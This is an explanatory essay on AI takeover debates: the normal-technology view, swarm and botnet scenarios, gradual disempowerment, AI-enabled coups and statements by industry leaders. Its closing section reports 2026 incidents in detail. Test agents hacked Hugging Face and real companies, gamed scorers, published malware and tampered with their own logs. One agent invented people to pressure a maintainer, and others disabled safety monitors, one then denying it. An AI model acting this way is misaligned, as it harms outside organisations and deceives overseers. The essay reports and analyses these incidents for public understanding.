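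An agent might not need to be reliable to be dangerous. Nageswaran, in *Do humans know when to stop?* (2026), reports an argument by the Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch, who thinks AI must succeed nearly every time to replace a worker, but could pose a large danger if its hacking succeeded perhaps only half the time. That seems right for attacks that are easy to repeat, but wrong for a plan that a single failure would expose, because the victims would then start looking for the attacker. A takeover would probably involve both kinds of step.

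METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are usually self-contained, with a result that a program can check, and nobody is trying to stop the agent. Neither measurement covers factories or armies. The International AI Safety Report 2026 looked more directly at the abilities an AI would need to take control. As The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) notes, it found early signs of some of them, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. That report came out in February 2026, well before GPT-6 Astra.

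### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. Their argument doesn't depend on AI progress stopping. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they use "normal" to describe even very important technologies. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026) that existential threats are a valid worry, but that AI's large effects will take decades.

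Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They argue that more capable AI leads to a loss of control only if it also gains power. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that it will gain power, so they try to make sure it has good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power. For example, a system that recommends drug doses may know more than any doctor, but it can't poison anyone if a pharmacist has to approve the order and refuses dangerous doses.

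Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the scale of intelligence on which Musk places chimpanzees, humans and AI. People today have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool. They therefore think AI alone should be compared with people who use AI. In chess, the human partner adds almost nothing because the game rewards fast calculation, but they think few important tasks are like that. They predicted that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

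Scott Alexander objected that there is no reason to think evolution made people as good at forecasting as anything could be. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they meant people using tools, not unaided brains. A trained team with good data and simple software may already predict elections almost as well as anyone could, because the remaining errors are due to chance.

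Their prediction about persuasion looks less well supported. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily, so donating isn't clearly against anyone's interests. But the result suggests that trained human persuaders weren't close to the limit of how persuasive one can be.

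Comparing AI with people who use AI also assumes that the AI helping people is on their side. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another, both copies may have the same fault. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using simpler, more reliable systems to oversee more capable ones, which would help if the simpler system could follow what the more capable one was doing.

#### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs around it. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

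A failure in hospitals shows why people remain cautious about relying on AI. The software company Epic sold a tool meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of the facts it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected sepsis that doctors had already detected.

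This is also their answer to the paperclip story. Someone might tell a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it runs red lights or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. An AI system has to do well in unimportant jobs before people trust it with important ones.

Testing AI systems before giving them more power works against clumsy systems. It works less well against a system that behaves properly because it knows it is being tested, since that system would pass every test. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem. They note that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to catch it, and that further defences would remain if they missed it. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this approach fails once the model is much cleverer than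 its examiners. The disagreement is partly about whether methods for detecting deception will improve as fast as models' ability to deceive. Experiments on current models can help to answer that question.

#### Ordinary safeguards

Having a person approve every action isn't a good solution, in Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It wastes most of the benefit of automation, and the person soon approves everything without looking. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere:

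- "Least privilege" means giving a system access only to the files and tools that its task requires.
- A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when some measurement passes a limit. Stock exchanges adopted new ones after automated trading contributed to a sudden crash in 2010.
- Reversible design lets people undo what a system has done.
- Monitoring alerts a person when a system starts to behave unusually.

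None of these requires the AI to have good goals, and companies can use them now. Narayanan and Kapoor think that competition will often encourage companies to control their AI well, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo did well while Cruise and Uber, which had worse safety records, dropped out.

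The essay is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. It excludes military AI, where a government might be most willing to give an AI system weapons. It also describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's but doesn't predict what comes after that, which is when many people who fear a takeover expect it to happen.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it didn't seem particularly hard. They also admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI learned to improve itself. They have been checking for that, and in an August 2026 essay, listed in their *At a glance*, they argued that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. They based this on two case studies in which agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions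 rejected the results. Two cases are few, and later agents might succeed.

Critics have mostly attacked their views on safety. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), accepted that AI would change the labour market slowly but thought its dangers could arrive quickly. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), argued that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't a reason to think the essay is false.

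Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They agree that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it, so their case for safety depends on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers, as well as on slow adoption. They are hopeful because programs have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and defenders learned to use them. But they expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at particular risk.

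They changed their position most in September 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while developers are still building and testing a model. They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in one area, such as hacking, while staying weak in others. They used to describe control as fairly easy but now call it an unsolved problem that needs urgent investment, though they still think spending on control will do more good than spending on alignment.

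These are large concessions, because the original essay held that AI becomes dangerous mainly when people deploy it, which would give society years to prepare. A system that escapes from a laboratory skips the deployment stage. But Narayanan and Kapoor think the incidents also support their claim that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it can do serious harm. The agents hid their actions poorly, and the public reacted fiercely. This is evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view that there will be no useful warning, and it would be stronger if companies and governments went on to fix the problem.

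### Could a swarm of agents take over the internet?

On 12 September 2026, two days before Narayanan and Kapoor's update, Dario Amodei of Anthropic interpreted the same incidents with more alarm. In an essay calling for slower development, he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm like the group of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* (2026). A botnet is a network of computers that an attacker has hijacked, usually without their owners noticing. Amodei thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

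In *Could AI really take over the internet?* (2026), several computer scientists told CBS News that AI was unlikely to do so. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said that the internet is a network of networks, with millions of routers from different manufacturers running different operating systems. An attack that works on one router may fail on another. The internet has no central switch, and engineers designed it to keep working when parts of it fail.

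Diversity helps, but the internet is less diverse than a count of its routers suggests. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said in Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that agents could have a global impact by compromising a few widely used software providers. Still, the CrowdStrike failure affected less than 1 percent of Windows computers, and nobody lost control of the internet.

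The other main obstacle is computing power. John Thickstun of Cornell University told CBS News that a takeover would need an enormous amount of it, advanced chips are scarce, and AI would need human help to get many more. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because the hijacked devices do simple jobs such as sending spam. A swarm of AI agents needs powerful models running all the time, and a hijacked doorbell camera can't run one. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that this constrains AI swarms in a way that it never constrained ordinary botnets. A company can cut off agents that use its model, while agents that use a model anyone can download still need somebody to pay for the computers.

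How constrained a swarm is depends on where it runs. By Chan and colleagues' figures, 100,000 agents each doing one eight-hour task a day would use only 0.5 percent of OpenAI's computing capacity. Hacking might take many more tokens than the tasks behind those figures, but a swarm inside a large AI company wouldn't have to find its own computers. It would, however, have to hide from the people who could switch it off. A swarm that had escaped would be harder to switch off, but it would have to find computers to run on.

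Agents might also avoid part of the problem by writing ordinary malicious software, which can spread without an AI model running on each machine. The Morris worm of 1988, a short program by a graduate student, infected perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a good analogy for what might be about to happen. But such software can't generate a new plan when defenders respond unless it stays connected to a model, and defenders could look for that connection.

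Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that the more useful question is what "take over" means in practice. Infecting many computers for a week is much easier than controlling nearly all of them while the world's engineers try to remove the infection. Amodei gave few details. Nothing published so far shows how agents would get from infecting many computers to controlling nearly all of them within a year, so the computer scientists have the better case on the literal claim.

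Some of these doubters still worry about smaller disasters. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". He thinks an agent could cause one without any hostile plan. For example, an agent told to collect data might break into websites to get data it couldn't otherwise reach. Marcus, who also doubts that agents could paralyse the internet, said they could cut off a region if they hacked a power station or used a stolen login to shut it down. Either event would be far smaller than an AI takeover, and people could recover from it, but a blackout could endanger hospital patients even if AI never takes control.

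## Would a takeover enslave people, kill them or sideline them?

If AI systems took control, how they treated people would depend partly on how useful people were to them. At first they might need human workers. Later they might want only the land and energy that people use, or nothing from people at all. Lasting enslavement is probably the least likely outcome, because a slave owner profits only if a slave's work is worth more than the food, shelter and guards the slave requires.

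### Why an AI might need human hands

Machines still can't do most physical work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.3 million industrial robots in 2023, mostly arms that stay in one spot, while roughly 3.5 billion people had jobs. An AI system that seized power tomorrow would need people to mine copper, repair power lines and run chip factories. Even if each robot could replace one worker, the number of robots would have to double almost ten times before they could do all of today's work. That would take about a decade at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one doubling every three months. (An AI wouldn't need all of today's work, since it has no use for hairdressers, so the real gap is smaller.)

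During that time, an AI might force people to work. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that landowners tend to adopt serfdom or slavery when land is plentiful and workers are scarce, because free workers could then demand high wages or leave to farm for themselves. An AI with plenty of computing power but few robots would be in a similar position, with a strong motive to stop its workers from striking. Cameras and automated guards would also make forced labour cheaper to supervise than ever before.

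An AI that controlled a lot of money could pay people to work instead of forcing them. Many of them might not know they were working for an AI, since most employees of large companies have never met the owners. Forced labour is also risky in skilled jobs. A technician who hates his captors can contaminate a chip factory and ruin weeks of production. An AI would probably use force mainly when people refused to sell it something it couldn't do without.

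Once an AI had enough robots, it would have little reason to force people to work. Americans kept about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but about 3 million by 1960. Farmers had no reason to plough with horses once tractors could do it for less. An AI would keep human slaves permanently only if it valued human obedience for its own sake, or if machines could never do some necessary job cheaply.

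### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

People might still find paid work even if machines were better at everything. Suppose a robot can assemble 100 circuit boards or pack 50 boxes in an hour, while a person can assemble 1 board or pack 5 boxes. Packing five boxes would take the robot six minutes, enough time to assemble ten boards. If each board is worth $1, the robot's owner gains by paying a person anything less than $10 for an hour of packing. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in packing, because she gives up fewer boards per box than the robot does.

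The most she can earn is the robot time she saves multiplied by the value of that time. This limit changes if robots become scarcer or more plentiful:

| Value of an hour of robot time | Highest wage for an hour of packing |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 |
| $100 | $10 |
| $10 | $1 |

In every row, she has a comparative advantage in packing. But if food and rent cost her $3 for every hour she works, she can't live on the wage in the last row. A slave owner who spent the same $3 on her keep could make up to $7 an hour in the middle row, before paying for guards, but would lose at least $2 an hour in the last row.

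Economists mostly accept this arithmetic but disagree about which row will apply. Noah Smith, an American economics writer, argued in 2024 that people will always have uses for more computing power than exists. An hour of AI time would then stay expensive, and human wages could be higher than they are now. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, responded to this kind of argument in 2025, saying that companies could add AI workers much faster than the world can add land and other resources. Each extra worker, human or AI, would then produce less than the one before, and wages could fall below what people need to survive.

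In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 model, wages can keep rising if there is always some work that machines can't do, but they collapse if machines can do everything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a simplified version in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages today would therefore be consistent with either continued growth or a later collapse.

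People might also avoid becoming much poorer by ignoring the machines and continuing to trade with one another, but only if they keep the resources they need. If data centres took up most of the farmland, people couldn't go back to the old economy. Smith accepts that AI could cause hardship by competing with people for energy and land, and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes this exception central to its argument.

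These economists disagree mainly about how scarce AI's time will remain and how expensive AI will make necessities, and nobody knows either yet. They all assume that AI systems, or their owners, would trade for what they want instead of taking it.

### Would an AI spare people it didn't need?

According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, an AI's gains from trading with humans fall to zero as it stops depending on them. In reply to the objection that such an AI could just leave people alone, the paper argues that people lose out whenever the AI wants resources they have. For example, an AI that covered farmland with solar panels might starve people without trying to kill them.

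An AI might give up very little by leaving people alone, though. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build power stations in space could leave us the planet's sunlight and still have nearly all of the Sun's energy available. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an AI with even a slight concern for people might spare them for this reason. Yudkowsky replied to arguments like this in 2024 by pointing out that a man worth $170 billion won't give you $77 just because it's a tiny part of his fortune.

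Yudkowsky is right about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. Christiano's argument requires only that the AI care about them a little, which should be much easier to achieve than perfect alignment. But an AI would probably use resources on Earth before it could use those in space, so sparing people would limit it most early on. An AI that cared only a little might also keep just a few thousand people in something like a nature reserve, which most of us wouldn't consider a good outcome.

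An AI might also kill people, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, because they could fight back or build a rival AI. But it could prevent both without killing everyone, by controlling weapons and chip factories. A takeover by an indifferent AI could plausibly lead to extinction, but it wouldn't necessarily do so.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose their power without any AI system seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. Voting and boycotts also push them to do so, but a government needs people to pay taxes, fight its wars and staff its offices. If AI can replace people in these roles, the government has less reason to keep them healthy, educated and content.

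The process could go like this:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because competitors that do so can charge less.
2. Wages, now about 60 percent of American national income, shrink as a share of the economy. People have relatively less to spend, so companies produce relatively less for them.
3. Governments get most of their money by taxing AI companies' profits. They no longer lose much revenue when ordinary people are poor or badly educated.
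4. AI systems take over much of the work of the police and the army. Officers can no longer refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and protests become easier to prevent.
5. AI companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.

None of these steps requires an AI system to disobey anyone. A shop owner who replaces her accountant with AI may be making a sensible decision. Aligning each system with its user doesn't solve the problem, because the danger comes from the combined effect of millions of such decisions.

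Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food or housing even though the economy looks rich on paper. Absolute disempowerment could eventually lead to extinction.

The first result needn't feel like oppression. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three kinds of disempowerment that Bales distinguished in 2024. In domination, AI systems exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they make people less able to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. A comfortable population could be disenfranchised without much domination or incapacitation, which is roughly the future Musk expects.

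Governments could tax AI companies and share out the money, but this would make the economy safer for people only if the state kept acting in their interest. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. People who depend on a government payment have less power over the government than people whose taxes it needs. If officials threatened to stop the payments, citizens might have nothing to withhold in return.

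#### What oil states suggest

Some governments already depend very little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most rely on oil revenue. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and powerful families without taxing ordinary people much, and many allow little democracy.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose interest in their citizens. It claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This claim is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on their citizens. Saudi Arabia is better evidence for relative disempowerment, since its citizens are fairly well off but can't vote out their rulers.

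Norway is the best counterexample. It found large oil fields in 1969, when it already had a strong democracy, and its citizens still control the government and benefit from the oil money. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a state gets rich from something other than its people's work. But Norway still taxes its workers heavily and needs them to run its hospitals and army, so it isn't a full test of the argument.

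#### Objections

People could use their votes to stop the process. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, says humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that taxing AI might do less economic harm than taxing people, who may work less when they keep less of their pay. Voters don't have to be economically useful to get what they want. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies politicians are afraid to cut their pensions.

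This is a good reply as long as officials obey election results. They do so partly because soldiers, judges and other citizens would resist if they didn't, and automation could weaken that resistance. Retired people also live among workers who love them and expect to retire one day. It's not clear that a government would treat people as well if none of them worked.

Another objection is that people can keep control of what matters to them without controlling AI directly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defends a version of this. Most of us can't direct our surgeon's hands, for example, but we can choose whether to have the operation. Such choices protect us only while we have real alternatives. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that important infrastructure could become so dependent on AI that removing the AI would risk collapse.

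The timing is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalls before it can replace most workers, soldiers and officials, governments will still need people. And if organisations adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, voters will have decades to respond.

Kulveit and his co-authors make a strong case that automation would weaken some of the reasons governments serve people. They are less convincing about how far governments would then neglect people, because no society has ever stopped needing its people.

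### How people could use AI to enslave other people

Human rulers are more likely than machines to want slaves permanently. Rulers have often valued servants and obedient subjects for status as well as work, so cheap robots might not end the demand for them. Forced labour already exists without advanced AI. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021.

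*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Today a coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Communist hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A general with obedient AI soldiers wouldn't need human troops to cooperate.

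They describe three ways it could happen:

- A head of government or a company could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey only him.
- Someone could secretly train AI systems to be loyal to him. The systems would behave normally until he needed them, even if the army had bought them for its own use.
- A few people at an AI company could get exclusive access to systems that are much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

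Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, have auditors look for secret loyalties, and give several independent institutions access to the most powerful systems. Wider access might help a parliament with good AI advisers notice a plot, but it would also give more people a chance to misuse the systems.

Some people think this kind of coup is more likely than a takeover by AI itself. It doesn't require the AI to develop goals of its own, which is one of the most disputed steps in the case for a machine takeover. Many people in history have wanted absolute power, and many coups have succeeded. A president or chief executive also starts with money, staff and legal authority, so he might succeed with AI that is far too weak to take over by itself. If developers learned to make AI perfectly obedient, machine takeovers would become much less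 likely, but coups would become easier.

On the other hand, plotters would face governments and companies with powerful AI of their own, and engineers might expose an AI's secret loyalty to the plotters before it could be used. The two dangers also overlap, because someone who replaces his soldiers and officials with AI has to trust systems he can't fully check, and he removes the people who could have stopped those systems. If the systems turned out to have their own goals, they could keep the power he had gathered.

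If the systems did stay obedient, the dictator might be almost impossible to overthrow. Past tyrants had to worry about mutinies and strikes, and they eventually died. An automated state could prevent mutinies and strikes, and it might keep following a dead ruler's instructions. Lasting enslavement therefore seems more plausible under a human with obedient machines than under machines that don't care about people.

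### Altman, Wang and Amodei in November 2026

The people who run AI companies have recently argued in public about whether humanity might hand over its power voluntarily. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that people in the AI industry largely accept that AI will increasingly control governments and companies, a view he called the "silent consensus". He thought they accepted this because it seemed inevitable, not because they thought it was good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball published the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026) and said it was his own opinion.

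On the same day, Sam Altman said people shouldn't willingly let AI decide humanity's direction, even if it becomes far more capable than they are, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes him as saying that month that it was "a terrible sales pitch" to offer a cure for cancer in return for "all agency and control and voice in the future". He treated the handover mostly as a choice, but Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he also wanted companies to consider competitive pressure and accidental transfers of control.

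Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, worried more about whether people could keep control. In a post on 22 November, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine people controlling either "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors, or a system 1,000 times smarter than humans. But he called it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the industry only has to make it safe. In a second post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he said Mark Zuckerberg wanted all AI companies to use most of their computing power for serving customers rather than for self-improvement.

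*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. It also cited a February interview in which Amodei said that people would want to leave decisions to AI where lives or safety were at stake. A company spokesperson answered that Amodei had often argued for human control. Amodei joined the argument on 25 November, after the article appeared.

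In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei rejected government by AI. He compared it to dictatorship, whose defenders have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions. Even if those defenders were right, he wrote, people shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination in return. Unlike governing, he thinks, specific jobs such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug are often good to automate, but society may want limits where automation would put many people out of work or let AI improve too fast to control. He also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

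All three men therefore say that people should keep their authority. Amodei's distinction is sensible, and it may explain his remark from February, since letting AI drive ambulances isn't the same as letting it run the country. But Castro (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate the two questions. If gradual disempowerment is a real danger, people could lose political power by automating one ordinary job after another, even if every government forbade rule by AI.

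Anthropic shows how quickly a company can come to depend on AI. According to The Straits Times, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September, and each new version speeds up work on the next. Amodei wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. As Claude does more of the work, people will have to put more effort into understanding it, and competitors that skip that effort may gain an advantage.

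On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman went further than Altman had earlier that month, arguing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Such limits address Wang's worry more directly than a promise not to surrender, but one company's limit won't help much if its competitors ignore it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that AI companies have no stable plan for avoiding a handover, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence at all.

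People who sell AI have done most of the arguing, and they have an obvious interest in sounding responsible. Gary Marcus supported democratic oversight but, EconoTimes reports, complained that ordinary people have little say in which potentially dangerous AI products companies release.

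## What have AI systems done so far, and how does each side read it?

During tests in 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of at least four real organisations and tried to trick people into running malicious code. In ordinary coding work, two agents switched off or weakened the software that monitored them. According to The Decoder, METR had already recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or fabricated results. No investigator has reported an agent trying to gain lasting power for itself. Most people in the dispute accept these facts but disagree about whether the incidents are early versions of a takeover or security failures that better engineering can prevent.

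### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular flaw, which the agent has to use to obtain secret text called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

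The most detailed independent account is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining records of what the agents did, including the reasoning the agents wrote out before acting. (When this section says that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, it refers to that written reasoning, and doesn't imply that the agent was conscious.)

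About 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given these tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal system they shared. About 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though for the test OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking.

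Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the scorer. As far as Wijk and his co-authors could tell, OpenAI used no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag.

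The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. On 10 July an agent found working login details for the site, and others hoped the company's private data would reveal how the scorer worked. After an agent got in on 11 July, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined the attack. About 700 took part in total. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons 100 of these agents gave for joining, and each agent could have more than one. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 wanted credentials or shared infrastructure more generally, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

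Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulating a real person, and the agent that had suggested the email dropped the idea. But these doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

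The agents also cooperated more than anyone had asked them to. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others risked or ended their own runs to learn something that might help the rest. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which could explain some of this cooperation.

At least 20 percent of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent succeeded in small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the goal was to fool a scorer the agents imagined, not people. The agents often reasoned about getting around automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from humans.

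Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. One of these wrote that the service was probably overloaded and said it would wait.

OpenAI had some earlier warning. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. The company investigated, paused some tests and replaced the affected system, and the replacement erased an earlier message board. OpenAI restarted its experiments on 7 July, and by the next evening agents were communicating again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several other signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour emerged in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and the company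 concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

Many of the investigation's roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. The main events are well supported, since Hugging Face also found the intrusion, but the counts of motives are less certain.

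### Tests at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden flag. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the test environment.

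Three models were responsible, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued anyway. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
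- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public website, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It had written early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. Then it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real and stopped.

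The newest model behaved best, which gives Anthropic some hope that better models will be safer. But it admits that three isolated incidents can't establish this, and that even the newest model went too far before it stopped.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found a less excusable case in the same week. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

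In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Another agent left public messages offering to work with agents attempting the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

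AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they didn't escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the intended limits. That mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI doesn't yet know whether or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

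### October and November 2026

Most of the summer's incidents happened in hacking tests, in which someone had told the agents to attack something. Several later disclosures concern more ordinary work. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports two cases from internal coding jobs. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol had instructions not to send messages on a workplace chat app and took them as permission to switch off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it hadn't.

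OpenAI said it didn't know whether the models had followed their instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring. The first explanation fits the chat app case quite well. It fits the second case less well because of the false denial, although AI models often describe their own work wrongly without any plan to deceive.

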